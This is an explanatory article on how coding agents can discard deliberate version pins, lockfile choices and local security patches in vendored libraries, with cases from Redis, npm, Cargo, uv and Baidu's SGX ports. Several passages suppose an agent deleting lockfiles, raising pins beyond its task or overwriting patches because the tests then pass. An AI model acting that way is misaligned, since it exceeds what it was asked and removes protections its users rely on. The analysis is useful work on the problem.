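# Coding agents, pinned dependencies and patched vendored libraries

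## Pins, lockfiles and patched copies of libraries

Most software uses libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote and published for reuse. A library that a project uses is called a dependency. Because libraries keep changing, the project's team has to choose which version of each one to use. They usually choose a recent version without much thought, but sometimes they deliberately stay on an old one, or copy the library's source code into their own repository (the project's files and their history) and change the copy.

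Coding agents now edit pins, lockfiles and patched copies of libraries. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands in a repository. With one short command, it can undo a team's choice of version or wipe out the team's changes to a copied library, and the result tends to look like routine maintenance. No published study seems to count how often agents undo such deliberate choices. There is evidence on related questions, but understanding it takes some familiarity with the files involved.

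### Versions, ranges and pins

A version number usually has three parts. Under the convention in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, authors raise the first part (major) when they make a change that can break code written against the library, the second (minor) when they add something without breaking existing code, and the third (patch) when they only fix bugs. Upgrading from 11.1.0 to 11.1.1 should therefore be harmless, while upgrading to 12.0.0 may require work. But as Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025) point out in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, nobody can enforce the convention across a whole community of authors, and minor and patch releases sometimes break the projects that adopt them. The convention itself includes advice to verify upgrades.

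Developers list the libraries a project needs in a manifest, such as package.json for JavaScript, pyproject.toml for Python or pom.xml for Java. A package manager reads the manifest and downloads the libraries. Its resolver picks the versions by looking for a set that satisfies every declared requirement. A requirement can be a range of acceptable versions or a pin, which accepts exactly one.

Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, reproduce a real range from a project named modelina. Here it is beside the same line rewritten as a pin, with the version that ends up in the lockfile, a generated file that lists what the resolver chose:

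| | Line in the manifest | Entry in the lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| Range | `"@apidevtools/json-schema-ref-parser": "^11.1.0"` | `"version": "11.1.1"` |
| Pin | `"@apidevtools/json-schema-ref-parser": "11.1.0"` | `"version": "11.1.0"` |

A caret before a version number permits any change that leaves the left-most non-zero number unchanged, according to Debian's *SEMVER(7)* manual page, so `^11.1.0` covers everything from 11.1.0 up to but not including 12.0.0. Without the caret, `11.1.0` matches only that exact version, as npm's *Types of Dependencies* explains.

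What a reader can infer from a pin depends on the tool. npm, the default package manager for JavaScript, saves a new dependency as a version range unless the developer adds the option `--save-exact` or changes the setting. Maven, a package manager for Java, uses a single fixed version by default. Vikram and colleagues attribute this to Java libraries' history of shipping breaking changes in small releases. A bare version number in package.json therefore suggests that somebody overrode the default at some point, but in a pom.xml it suggests almost nothing.

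### What the lockfile holds in place

The manifest lists only direct dependencies, the libraries that the project itself declares. Those libraries have their own dependencies, which are transitive dependencies of the project. In an example from Vikram and colleagues, version 3.3.0 of the Java library gemini depends directly on jackson-databind 2.10.0 and transitively on guava 15.0.

Pinning a direct dependency doesn't pin that dependency's own dependencies. An older page of npm's documentation gives an example in which project A uses B, and B uses C. If B accepts a range of versions of C, a new release of C can reach A even though B hasn't changed, and pinning B in A's manifest doesn't prevent this. A lockfile helps because it lists the exact version of every package, including C. Package managers generate the lockfile, and Gamage and colleagues note that developers are not supposed to edit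 it by hand.

A plain `npm install` compares the manifest with the lockfile. If the locked version satisfies the manifest, npm installs it. Otherwise, npm picks a new version that does and updates the lockfile to match. The stricter command `npm ci` leaves the manifest unchanged and requires the two files to agree. Other tools are strict by default. Gamage and colleagues found that Poetry (Python) and Gradle (Java) stop the build when they encounter a conflict.

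All of this works only if a team keeps its lockfile in the repository. Of the 4,859 open-source projects that Gamage and colleagues collected, 81.4% did so by March 2025, but the share ranged from 99.7% for Go projects to 0.9% (3 of 323) for Gradle projects. Gradle generates a lockfile only on request, and few projects seem to request one.

A lockfile can hold a library at an old version even when the manifest doesn't pin it. Flavio Copes' *The package-lock.json guide* describes a project whose manifest allows `^5.6.0` of the web framework Fastify and whose lockfile lists 5.6.0. A later install without the lockfile might choose 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. If someone on that team knows that 5.7.0 breaks one of their plugins and has left the lockfile alone for that reason, the only record of the decision is a version number in a generated file, and only that person knows the reason for it.

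### Copies with local changes

Some projects skip the package manager for certain libraries. Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, defines vendoring as copying a dependency's source code into the project's own and building the two together. The result is a vendored copy, and the project that publishes the library is its upstream. A team with a vendored copy can fix a bug without waiting for upstream. A change the team makes to the copy that is not in upstream's release is a local patch. Zimmermann considers vendoring a poor long-term arrangement because every team then has to integrate patches by hand.

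The database Redis is a convenient specimen because its maintainers wrote down what they had done. The repository has a directory `deps` for vendored libraries, and Redis' *README.md* for that directory, in the edition that went with version 3.2.6, covers how to upgrade each of them. Simplified, and with one later change added, part of the directory looks like this:

```
deps/
  linenoise/              same as upstream
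  lua/src/ldo.c           local patch: bytecode check removed
  lua/src/lbaselib.c      local patch: overflow fix from 2025
```

Redis uses an unchanged copy of Linenoise, a small library for editing command lines, so the upgrade instructions are to remove the directory and put the new source tree in its place. Redis modifies its copy of Lua, a scripting language that lets users run small programs inside the database, so the maintainers ask for a manual procedure based on a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions. One difference they list is a security fix in the file `ldo.c`. Official Lua 5.1 checks the first byte of a script to see whether it is bytecode (already compiled code) and, if so, loads it directly. The Redis maintainers removed that check so that nobody can give the database bytecode to execute.

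The overflow fix dates from June 2025, when a Redis developer changed `lbaselib.c` to stop Lua scripts from causing an integer overflow and possibly running an attacker's code (CVE-2025-46817). Debian (2025) added the patch to its Redis 7.0.15 package that October. Redis's copy of Lua is based on version 5.1.5, which Redis brought in about 13 years ago. The official Lua 5.1.5 archive predates the fix, so replacing Redis's copy with a clean download brings the flaw back.

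An unmodified copy may not stay unmodified. In Redis 3.2.6, jemalloc, the library that manages Redis's memory, was unmodified, like linenoise, and maintainers could replace it in the same two steps. Later instructions from Redis list changes to jemalloc that someone has to redo by hand after an upgrade. A person or model still following the old procedure would lose those changes.

### Three acts, requested and unrequested

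An agent can overturn such choices in three ways. It can raise a pinned version by editing the number in the manifest or by running an install command that names a newer release. It can regenerate the lockfile, typically by deleting the file and installing again. The manifest stays unchanged, but the resolver picks versions again, so any version fixed only by the lockfile may change. Or it can replace a patched copy with the upstream release. This is the correct procedure for `deps/linenoise`, but in `deps/lua` it removes two security fixes.

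Maintainers can resync a vendored copy, that is, bring it up to a newer upstream release, either by replacing it or by merging the new release into it and trying to keep the local patches. Valkey, a database project that started from Redis's code, merges new releases of one of its libraries with a single Git command. Its maintainers write in their instructions that the command "should hopefully merge the local changes into the new version".

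Sometimes the user asks for an upgrade, as in "Move us to version 12" or "update our copy of Lua". The agent should then do it well, for instance by noticing the local patch and carrying it over. In other cases the user asks for something else, such as a fix for a failing test, and the agent raises a version along the way, perhaps because an error message mentioned the library or because a newer release has a function that would make the task easier. Unless the user reads the diff closely, they may never learn that the version changed.

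Many requests fall in between. "Update our dependencies" and "clear the security warnings" both literally cover a given pin, though the person typing may not have had that pin in mind. Even an explicit request shows only that somebody wanted the upgrade. The pin may still have a purpose that the person asking has forgotten, or never learned because they joined the team after the colleague who knew it had left.

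### The reason is not in the file

A version number records which version a project uses but not why. One team may have written `11.1.0` because 11.1.1 corrupts its output, and another may have written the same line because a tutorial used that version three years ago. The first is a deliberate pin, meaning that somebody chose the version for a reason that still matters to the project. An upper limit on a range also counts if a team chose it for such a reason, as does a locked version that a team knowingly leaves in place. Projects pin deliberately for many reasons, from compatibility to distrust of new releases.

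A deliberate pin can also be a stale pin, which is any pin to an outdated version when a newer one exists. Vikram and colleagues formally define a pin as stale when the project depends on the older version, the newer version came out after the older one but before the project's own release, and the newer version has a higher number within the same major version. For example, release 3.3.0 of the library gemini had a stale pin because it used jackson-databind 2.10.0 when 2.11.0 was already available. Every condition concerns dates and numbers, so a program can measure staleness across a whole ecosystem. The definition leaves out whether anyone had a good reason for the pin, which a program can't measure. An agent that looks only at the manifest and the list of published releases can't determine whether there was a good reason either.

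npm's file formats give developers little room to record why a project uses a particular version of a package. npm's *package-lock.json* page lists the fields of a lockfile entry, including the version, the address it came from, a checksum to verify the download and other metadata, but none for the reason that version was chosen. The manifest, package.json, also makes this hard because, according to npm's *package.json* page, it must be actual JSON, which has no syntax for comments. Formats such as pyproject.toml and pom.xml do allow comments, so developers can write the reason there.

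Local patches have the same problem. Comparing the vendored `ldo.c` with the official one shows that a check is missing, but not whether a maintainer removed it for security or somebody took it out while debugging and forgot to restore it. If anything, a missing check looks like a mistake. In this case the README explains the removal. But even these careful maintainers introduce their list of changes as "at least the following differences", so an agent can't assume that an unlisted change is an accident.

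### Two opposite errors

An agent can therefore err by undoing a choice that somebody made for good reason, or by keeping a harmful old version because it assumes that no pin should change or never checks the version. SemVer names two related problems in how developers declare dependencies. "Version lock" occurs when requirements are so tight that nobody can upgrade one package without new releases of everything that depends on it. "Version promiscuity" occurs when developers assume compatibility with more future versions than is reasonable.

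The standard example of harm from old code is the 2017 Equifax breach, in which attackers used a flaw in the Apache Struts library to obtain data on more than 140 million consumers. A fix existed, but the company took over two months to adopt it. Vikram and colleagues cite the breach as a drawback of pinning, though it is evidence about slow patching in general more than about pinning.

Redis is a more relevant example. In October 2025, Schaumann (2025), in *redis*, relayed news of another flaw in the database's Lua scripting to a security mailing list. The flaw, CVE-2025-49844, affected every version of Redis with Lua scripting. A logged-in user could send a script that manipulated Lua's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, and potentially run code on the server. Redis' *Security advisory CVE-2025-49844* (2025) rates it 10.0, the highest severity score. The bug had been in the source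 for about 13 years, according to a report by the security firm Wiz quoted in Security Affairs' *Redis patches 13-Year-Old Lua flaw enabling Remote Code Execution*. Redis has included its copy of Lua 5.1.5 for about as long.

But the maintainers had stayed on Lua 5.1 deliberately, because a newer Lua could break their users' scripts. An agent working in that directory could not have relied on any simple rule. Moving to a newer Lua risked breaking the scripts, restoring a clean copy of 5.1.5 would have removed the maintainers' own security fixes, and leaving every file alone would have left a vulnerability of the highest severity unpatched.

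## How an upgrade or a resync discards a deliberate choice

Some package manager commands install exactly what the lockfile lists, while others may choose versions again, and the two kinds can look almost the same. In npm, both `npm ci` and `npm install` install a complete set of libraries, but only `npm ci` is certain to leave the lockfile unchanged. Similarly, someone updating a vendored copy can either overwrite it with the new release or merge the release into it.

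### Strict installs, ordinary installs and starting over

Suppose a project's manifest allows `^1.4.0` of a library named `lib`, and its lockfile lists 1.4.2. The newest release, 1.5.0, contains a regression that rounds prices wrongly. Somebody on the team tried it, saw the wrong prices and went back to 1.4.2 without editing the manifest. The example is invented, but the results in this table follow from npm's documented rules:

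| What someone runs | Manifest afterwards | Lockfile afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `npm ci` | `^1.4.0` | 1.4.2 |
| `npm install` | `^1.4.0` | 1.4.2 |
| `npm install lib@latest` | `^1.5.0` | 1.5.0 |
| Delete the lockfile and the installed packages, then `npm install` | `^1.4.0` | 1.5.0 |

A plain `npm install` keeps the locked version, 1.4.2, because it satisfies `^1.4.0`. Even if someone raised the range to `^1.4.1`, 1.4.2 would still fit, and npm would only update the lockfile's metadata. But `npm install lib@latest` fetches the newest release and, by default, saves it in the manifest as a range. If the manifest had contained the exact pin `1.4.2`, this command would have raised the version and also turned the pin into a range.

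Deleting the lockfile is harder to spot. The manifest, which people edit by hand, stays the same, so a reviewer who looks only there finds nothing. The change from 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 is in the lockfile, probably among dozens of others, because npm has also chosen a version of every other library again.

A strict install with `npm ci` won't catch the change afterwards, because version 1.5.0 satisfies `^1.4.0` and the new lockfile therefore agrees with the manifest. According to npm's documentation, one purpose of the lockfile is to guarantee that teammates, deployments and automated builds all install the same dependencies. Once an agent has committed the new lockfile, they will all install the version with the regression.

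An upper limit in the manifest would have prevented this. With `>=1.4.0 <1.5.0`, the resolver could have moved to a later 1.4 release but no further, even without a lockfile. A decision recorded in the manifest therefore survives when the lockfile is regenerated, though an agent can still undo it by editing the manifest.

Other package managers have strict modes comparable to `npm ci`. In pnpm, which is also for JavaScript, the option is `--frozen-lockfile`. It is on by default in continuous integration (CI), the automated system that builds and tests each change, but off elsewhere. An agent running pnpm on a developer's laptop therefore gets the permissive behaviour unless it passes the option.

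According to Rust's documentation, the `--locked` option makes Cargo, Rust's package manager, stop with an error if the lockfile is missing or Cargo would have to change it. Cargo's `--frozen` option does the same and also blocks network access. *Locking and syncing*, from the documentation by Astral, uv's developer, explains that in uv, a Python tool, `--locked` raises an error when the lockfile is out of date, but `--frozen` uses the lockfile without checking. An agent that raises a version in pyproject.toml and then runs the tests with `uv run --frozen` is still testing the old version.

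| Tool | Stops on a mismatch | May adjust the lockfile to fit the manifest | Chooses newer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `npm ci` | `npm install` | `npm install lib@latest` |
| pnpm | `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` | `pnpm install` outside CI | `pnpm update` |
| uv | `uv run --locked` | `uv run`, `uv sync`, `uv lock` | `uv lock --upgrade` |
| Cargo | `--locked` | ordinary commands without `--locked` | `cargo update` |

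Adjusting a lockfile usually preserves the versions already locked. uv adjusts the file automatically, even before `uv tree`, a command that displays dependencies. Astral states that a new release doesn't make a lockfile outdated, and that uv changes a locked version only if the project's declared limits exclude it. Deleting the file removes this protection because the resolver no longer has an old version to prefer.

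A small difference in a Cargo command can change which dependencies move. According to Rust's *cargo-update(1)*, `cargo update foo` moves only `foo` and any of its dependencies that have to move with it. Without a package name, `cargo update` moves every dependency. `cargo generate-lockfile` creates a missing lockfile, but it also rebuilds an existing one with the latest available version of every package, according to Rust's *cargo-generate-lockfile(1)*. An agent can preview an update by adding `--dry-run` to `cargo update`, and npm and pnpm have the same option for installs.

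### What leads an agent to these commands

An agent can end up running any of these commands while working on something else. The cases below come from documentation and human developers. They show that ordinary work creates reasons to run these commands, but not how often agents do so. Measuring that would require studies of the changes agents actually make.

A failed install is the most direct way to lose pinned versions, because the error message may include the command that discards them. In *Cannot install with "frozen-lockfile" because pnpm-lock.yaml is absent*, tomwray13 posted a build log from the hosting service Railway. pnpm warned that it was ignoring an incompatible lockfile, then stopped because it had no lockfile. The last line of the error suggested `pnpm install --no-frozen-lockfile`. The cause appears to be a mismatch between the lockfile's format and the installed pnpm,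 which a matching version of pnpm would probably fix. The suggested command also gets past the error, but it lets pnpm choose versions without the old lockfile.

Another Railway user, santiarr, reported in *I keep getting "frozen-lockfile" in my recent builds when adding packages* that the build worked again after deleting the lockfile and reinstalling everything. A Railway employee replied that the build couldn't find a lockfile and that the repository should include one. An agent whose goal is a passing build can also delete the lockfile and reinstall, and the passing build will seem to confirm that this was right.

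A dependency conflict can make it harder for an agent to keep a pinned version. *Resolving merge conflicts*, a page in the documentation for the PHP package manager Composer, describes two branches of a project. One adds package A, which requires package B, and locks B at 1.0.0. The other adds package C, which conflicts with every version of B below 1.2.0. If the team has kept B at 1.0.0 for a reason, an agent that only has to add C should look for an older release of C or report the conflict. Raising B is less work and clears the error, but it discards the team's choice.

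npm can get past some conflicts without raising anything. A peer dependency is a library that a package expects the surrounding project to supply, as a plugin expects its framework. With `--force`, npm allows conflicting peer dependencies in the project itself. The pin stays in place, but the plugin then runs against a framework version that its authors didn't declare support for. An agent can thus preserve a pin and still break the project.

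Security audits also create pressure to upgrade. `npm audit` compares the installed versions with a database of known vulnerabilities and by default exits with a failure code if it finds any, so the check fails in a project that runs it in CI. The obvious next command is `npm audit fix`. According to npm's documentation, it runs a full install, and with `--force` it may install versions outside the manifest's ranges, including new major versions. On the same page, npm strongly advises against `--force` for anyone without a clear idea of what they want to do.

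Even without `--force`, `npm audit fix` can change a package's version without fixing its vulnerability. In 36degrees, in *[BUG] npm audit makes unrelated minor/patch updates to packages*, a developer describes a small test with version 2.0.0 of `@tootallnate/once`, which had a low-severity vulnerability that only 3.0.1 fixes. The command moved the package to 2.0.1, which is still vulnerable. If a team had been holding 2.0.0 through its lockfile, the command would have discarded that choice. The issue carries npm's "Bug" label, so this behaviour may not last.

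npm prints a warning when it installs a release that the package's maintainers have marked as deprecated. The install still succeeds, so the version doesn't have to change, but an agent cleaning up build output might raise it to silence the warning.

Sometimes the old version lacks something the agent needs. Suppose an agent writes code that calls a function added to `lib` in 1.6.0, but the project has 1.4.2, so the test fails. The agent could write the code another way or install 1.6.0 by number. If it runs `npm install lib@latest` instead, and the newest release is 2.3.0, it moves the project to a new major version for a function that was available two minor releases up. The new code now works, but the upgrade may have broken other code that the agent wasn't looking at.

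Merge conflicts in the lockfile are the best documented of these occasions. They occur when two branches change dependencies, and they can cover hundreds of generated lines. In a typical case from NIT Administrative Systems' *Lockfile Merge Conflict Resolution*, one developer installs 1.0.1 of a package, and another inadvertently moves it to 1.0.2 while installing something else. Editing such a file by hand is a bad idea. Merging the Composer example as text would produce a lockfile containing both B 1.0.0 and C, a combination that C's declaration does not allow.

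In *Solving conflicts in package-lock.json*, TkDodo argues against deleting the lockfile and running `npm install`, which would move every package to the newest version its range allows. TkDodo's blog had 362 dependencies with a major version of zero, for which SemVer guarantees no stability. A caret range is narrower for those packages (`^0.2.3` stops before 0.3.0), but even updates within that range aren't guaranteed to be compatible.

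TkDodo's safer procedure is to resolve conflicts in the manifest first, take the lockfile from the target branch, and run `npm install` again so that npm adds only what the new branch needs. Recent versions of npm can also merge a conflicted lockfile automatically. pnpm can do the same if both sides are valid lockfiles, though its *Working with Git* tells developers to review the result before committing it.

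These procedures still lose the other branch's exact versions when a developer keeps one branch's lockfile and adds the other branch's packages again. Composer's example uses almost the same numbers as the invented one: a package that the manifest allows as `^1.2.0` and the lockfile held at 1.2.0 can come back as 1.3.0. If the second branch existed to hold that package at 1.2.0, even a careful merge can undo that choice.

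### What an exact pin leaves free

In all of these cases, someone ran a command that changed a file in the repository. Transitive dependencies, which a pin doesn't cover, can also change version even when no file in the repository changes.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes measurements that the network-security company Corelight made in its own lab. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server is a small program that lets an AI assistant use another tool, such as a firewall's management console, on a user's behalf. Corelight had configured one server to run a single fixed release on an administrator's workstation. Over five weeks, with the configuration unchanged, that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the libraries for cryptography and login tokens.

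The coding assistants on the workstation started each server with uvx, a launcher that fetches and runs a Python package. The configuration pinned each server to a release tag, version or commit. For one community-made server, uvx used the package's declared dependencies and ignored the project's lockfile, which contained checksums. Each time uvx rebuilt the environment, it resolved about 60 underlying packages again from the public registry. Most starts reused a cached environment, but one server's cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days.

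The assistants only started a server, and the launcher carried out the upgrade without any agent deciding on it. Corelight also looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found 23 whose recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, install or image build. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that the first case wasn't peculiar to one workstation.

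Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to a specific commit, installed it once from a lockfile with checksums, started it without the launcher and switched off update checks. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and every time the list of installed packages matched the one from the first day. But freezing also keeps outdated packages in place. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. James Lagermann, who ran the work at Corelight, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning.

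### Overwriting and merging a patched copy

A vendored copy has no dependency resolver, so whoever resyncs it decides what happens to each line. Three versions of the code matter: the release the project originally copied (the base, B), the project's current copy (local, L) and the new upstream release (U). L is B plus the project's patches, so the patches are the difference L − B.

Overwriting means deleting L and putting U in its place. The result is U, and L − B is gone, except for any part of it that upstream happens to have adopted. A three-way merge uses all three versions instead. For each part of the code, the merge tool checks who has changed it since B:

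- If only the project changed it, the tool keeps the project's version.
- If only upstream changed it, the tool takes upstream's version.
- If both made the same change, the tool keeps that change once.
- If both changed it in different ways, the tool reports a conflict and somebody has to decide.

Consider an invented project that copied version 2.3.0 of a small parser written in C, changed three places in it and now wants 2.6.0. Each separate block of changed lines in a diff is called a hunk, so the local patch has three hunks:

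| Hunk | B (2.3.0) | L (local copy) | U (2.6.0) | Overwriting gives | Three-way merge gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer size | `malloc(n)` | `malloc(n + 1)` | `malloc(n + 1)` | `malloc(n + 1)` | `malloc(n + 1)` |
| Nesting limit | `MAX_DEPTH 1000` | `MAX_DEPTH 200` | `MAX_DEPTH 1000` | `MAX_DEPTH 1000` | `MAX_DEPTH 200` |
| Length check | `len > limit` | `len >= limit` | `len > opts->limit` | `len > opts->limit` | a conflict |

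The project found that the parser's buffer was one byte too small and reported the bug. Upstream accepted the fix, so U already contains it and the project no longer needs its patch. The lower nesting limit is the project's own decision, perhaps because its servers have little memory. Upstream never touched that line, so the merge keeps 200. In the length check, the project made the test stricter by one, and upstream moved the limit into a set of options. The correct merged line is presumably `len >= opts->limit`, which appears in none of the three versions, so someone has to understand both changes to write it.

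Overwriting keeps only one of the three hunks, the one upstream had adopted. The new code still compiles and passes upstream's tests, because upstream wrote them for its own code. Overwriting could even make a failing test pass. If upstream tests the parser on 500 levels of nesting, that test fails under the local limit of 200 and passes once the clean copy removes the limit. An agent that judges its work by the tests would take this as a sign of success.

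An agent can also lose a patch when resolving merge conflicts. Git lets a user settle every conflict in a file by taking one side. Taking upstream's side discards the stricter length check, while taking the local side keeps the check but discards upstream's change to the options, and the code may no longer compile.

### Why the merge needs the right base

Without the base version B, a merge tool can list the differences between the local copy L and the upstream version U, but it can't tell which side made each change. For example, comparing Redis's copy of Lua only with a newer official release wouldn't show whether Redis had removed the bytecode check or upstream had added it after Redis took its copy. Lua 5.1.5, the base, includes the check, so Redis must have removed it.

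A wrong base is worse than none because the merge appears to work. Suppose the project's notes list 2.4.0 as the version of the parser it copied, but the true base is 2.3.0. Upstream fixed a memory error in 2.4.0, so the fix is in the supposed base and in U, but not in L, which came from the older code. The merge tool treats the missing fix as a deliberate removal by the project, so it leaves the fix out and reports no conflict. The project ends up with version 2.6.0 without the memory fix.

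An agent that resyncs a vendored copy should therefore identify B before merging anything. The version number may be in a README, the message of the commit that first added the code, or the library's own source. If these sources disagree, or if the project copied an unreleased commit, the agent can compare the copy with several upstream versions and look for the closest one. Some projects keep B identifiable by storing L − B as separate patch files.

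### Why a clean merge can still be wrong

Even with the right base, a merge without conflicts shows only that the two sets of changes could be combined as text, not that the patch still works. Suppose version 2.6.0 of the parser still contains the `MAX_DEPTH` line, but the new code reads its nesting limit from the options instead. The merge correctly keeps `MAX_DEPTH 200`, but the constant no longer has any effect. Checking that the patch is still in the file won't reveal the problem.

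A patch can also keep working after an upgrade but no longer cover enough. For example, a project might have removed one way of loading untrusted code from a library, and a new release might add another in a different file. The merge keeps the removal but also brings in the new way. Only someone who knows why the project made the patch would think to check for this.

To catch such errors, a project needs tests that check whether its patch still does its job. For the parser, one test could check that input with 201 levels of nesting is refused. That test would fail both after an overwrite and after the clean merge that left `MAX_DEPTH` without effect.

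### A working example with 159 libraries

*Building and Maintaining a Third-Party Library Supply Chain* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers at Baidu Security, who had to solve this problem at scale, keep modified copies of Rust libraries. The copies run in Intel SGX, a processor feature that encrypts part of a program's memory so that even the operating system can't read it. Code in this protected area, called an enclave, mustn't trust the operating system and can't read files or start threads in the usual way.

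Most ordinary libraries do some of these things, so the team disables multithreading, removes functions that can't work in an enclave and replaces some untrusted sources of data. A port may take random numbers from a processor instruction instead of the operating system. Many of the local patches are therefore security measures, and overwriting a port with the upstream release could remove a protection that enclave developers rely on.

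The team started in April 2018 and had 159 libraries by September 2019. At first it followed upstream changes and merged them by hand, which soon became impractical. It then built a system around a bot that monitors each library's original repository and caches new upstream patches. The system tries to merge a library's cached patches when a patch's description contains a word such as "fix", "bug" or "release", when a month has passed since the last successful merge, or when more than ten patches have accumulated. Each port is a fork of the original Git repository, so Git can find the merge base in their shared history.

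If the patches conflict with the team's own changes, the system passes the merge to an expert, who resolves it by hand. After a successful merge, the system runs the library's tests in eight configurations, and a failed test also goes to a person. The team publishes a new version only once everything passes.

The team turned off automatic merging for five libraries: `rustls` and `webpki`, which handle encrypted connections and the certificates behind them; `ring` and `cryptocorrosion`, which implement cryptography; and `wasmi`, which runs WebAssembly programs. A maintainer reviews every upstream patch to these libraries, even if it would merge without conflict. This fits the team's observation that changes well tested upstream can still break inside an enclave, and that new functions may not suit the enclave's stricter assumptions.

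Roughly 15% to 25% of the automatic merges and test runs failed, and the team resolved most failures within three days. Some failures were unrelated to patches. About a tenth of the test failures came from network trouble, and on one day in July 2019, 58 runs failed because `libc`, which the team used unmodified, had introduced an incompatible change. The team catches such cases by running all its tests daily, even when it has merged nothing.

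Wang and colleagues write that one maintainer who knows SGX can manage all 159 libraries with this system. That is the team's account of its own system, and the failure rate includes only problems found during a merge or by a test. A merge that passed every test but weakened a protection would count as a success. The team accepted that risk for most of the libraries, but still had people read every change to the five where a silent error would do the most harm.

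## Why projects hold a version back or change a copy

Baidu's engineers could explain why they kept their own versions of 159 Rust libraries. Most pins come without an explanation, so researchers have had to ask the people who wrote them or read the commit messages.

### What JavaScript developers say about pinning

Jafari, Costa and colleagues (2020) asked developers the question most directly, in *Dependency Smells in JavaScript Projects*. They define "dependency smells" as recurring ways of handling dependencies that go against the usual guidelines and tend to cause trouble, and pinning is one of the seven they list. Of the 1,146 active open-source projects they examined, each with at least ten contributors, about 52% pinned at least one library and 7.5% seemed to pin everything.

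They also ran two surveys. In the first, twelve developers whom the researchers knew wrote down advantages and disadvantages of each practice, without hearing the word "smell". In the second, 41 people who answered a call on Twitter and in a Node.js community rated statements based on those answers. Finally, the researchers emailed 100 developers who had recently replaced an ordinary version range with something else, and asked them why. Twenty-eight replied, and these were the most common reasons for three of the changes:

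| What the developer had done | Replies | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned one exact version | 7 | A newer release had broken something (5), distrust of version numbers (3) |
| Narrowed the range to patch releases | 6 | A newer release had broken something (5), distrust of version numbers (2) |
| Fetched the library from a web address instead of npm | 10 | A fix they needed wasn't on npm (7), trying out unreleased features (4) |

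Some developers gave more than one reason. One of the seven who had pinned a library hadn't known about semantic versioning, so at least one of these pins served no purpose that an upgrade would undo.

Respondents to the second survey were much less favorable to pinning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, their average rating was 4.1 for the statement that pins increase bugs and vulnerabilities over time, 3.5 for the statement that somebody has to update pins by hand, and only 3.2 for the statement that pinning drastically reduces breaking changes. This doesn't really contradict the emails, because the survey asked for general opinions, whereas the emails went to people who had recently dealt with a particular library, and most of them had seen it break. The word "drastically" may also have made some respondents less willing to agree.

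*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, also reports that developers typically start pinning after an update has broken something. *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2017) found that developers weigh the work of updating against the benefit, and that each project sets its own priorities. A team can therefore choose to stay on an old version just because other work has higher priority.

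### A newer release that breaks something

In *An Empirical Study of Dependency Downgrades in the npm Ecosystem*, Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2019) studied packages that had moved to a newer version of a library and then gone back. They randomly sampled 371 of the almost 11,000 releases with such a downgrade and read the commit messages, release notes and discussions to find out why the packages had gone back.

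Cogo and colleagues describe the case of Ghost, a blogging platform that went back to version 2.1.1 of `mysql`, the library that connected it to its database. According to the commit message, this was because `mysql` had changed how it handled the character-set setting. Ghost's developers planned to stay on the old version until somebody fixed this or they found a way to handle it for their users. Cogo and colleagues don't class the change as a defect, because `mysql` may have worked as its developers intended. A test run would catch the problem only if some test used the affected setting.

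Other regressions are obvious. The developers of a package called urllib wrote that `tar` 2.2.1 broke their build. But some regressions do harm that wouldn't make an ordinary test fail. The developers of brokerjs went back to an older `css-loader` because rebuilding the project during development had become extremely slow. The developers of packery-angular went back to an older version of the test runner Karma because the newer one took about 30 seconds to exit. One of the developers who wrote to Jafari and colleagues worried about minor releases that add a visible option to a component before clients have approved it, which would lead to complaints even if every test passed.

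Even a failing test may not show why a newer version breaks a project. One developer said that newer versions of the library `esm` had broken a project's tests in obscure ways, and that a day of debugging hadn't revealed the cause. Someone who finds that pin later may see a passing build on the old version but no useful explanation of what goes wrong on the new one.

In the npm study, the median downgrade came 34.8 days after the upgrade, and only 5.6% came within a day. The problems may have surfaced earlier, since the researchers could date a downgrade only by the package's next published release. Still, developers took roughly nine times as long to undo an upgrade that came through a version range as one made by editing the manifest. Cogo and colleagues suspect that a deliberate upgrade makes it easier to see which library caused the problem. If so, an agent that regenerates a lockfile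 makes the cause harder to find, because it can change the versions of dozens of libraries at once.

Sometimes the newer release works on its own but conflicts with another library. The developers of yasgui-yasr returned to version 2 of jQuery so that it would work with jQuery UI, a set of interface components built on jQuery. An upgrade like this may break only the pages that use both libraries.

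Cogo and colleagues also found preventive downgrades, in which developers fixed a version to avoid trouble from future releases rather than in response to a particular bad one. In the project Parse Server, a developer proposed pinning everything after patch releases had caused two separate problems. In noflo-core, a bot opened a pull request to pin all the dependencies in the manifest.

Developers often don't deliberately choose the version in a preventive pin. In 68% of downgrades that replaced a range with a pin, they only deleted the caret or other range operator and left the number unchanged. This pinned whatever version was already in the manifest, perhaps unchanged since somebody first added the library.

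An agent should treat a pin meant only to avoid surprises differently from Ghost's. Ghost had to avoid any release of `mysql` with the new character-set behaviour. A team that only wants to avoid surprises can accept a newer version after testing it, as long as the manifest still allows exactly one version. Running `npm install lib@latest` replaces the pin with a range, which defeats its purpose even if the new version is good.

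### A change of licence

Some projects stay on the last release whose licence they can accept. HashiCorp published Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from configuration files, under the open-source Mozilla Public License up to version 1.5. Since version 1.6, Terraform has used the Business Source License, which restricts use of the code in products that compete with HashiCorp's. Akka, a library for concurrent programs in Java and Scala, moved to the same kind of licence with version 2.7. Redis added licence restrictions in version 7.4, and Fluent Assertions, a testing library for .NET, has required a paid licence for commercial use since version 8.

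Whether such a change matters depends on how a company uses the software. A company that runs Terraform on its own servers may have no problem with 1.6, but one that sells a competing service built on Terraform probably does. A pin to a version before 1.6 can therefore be deliberate at the second company but just out of date at the first.

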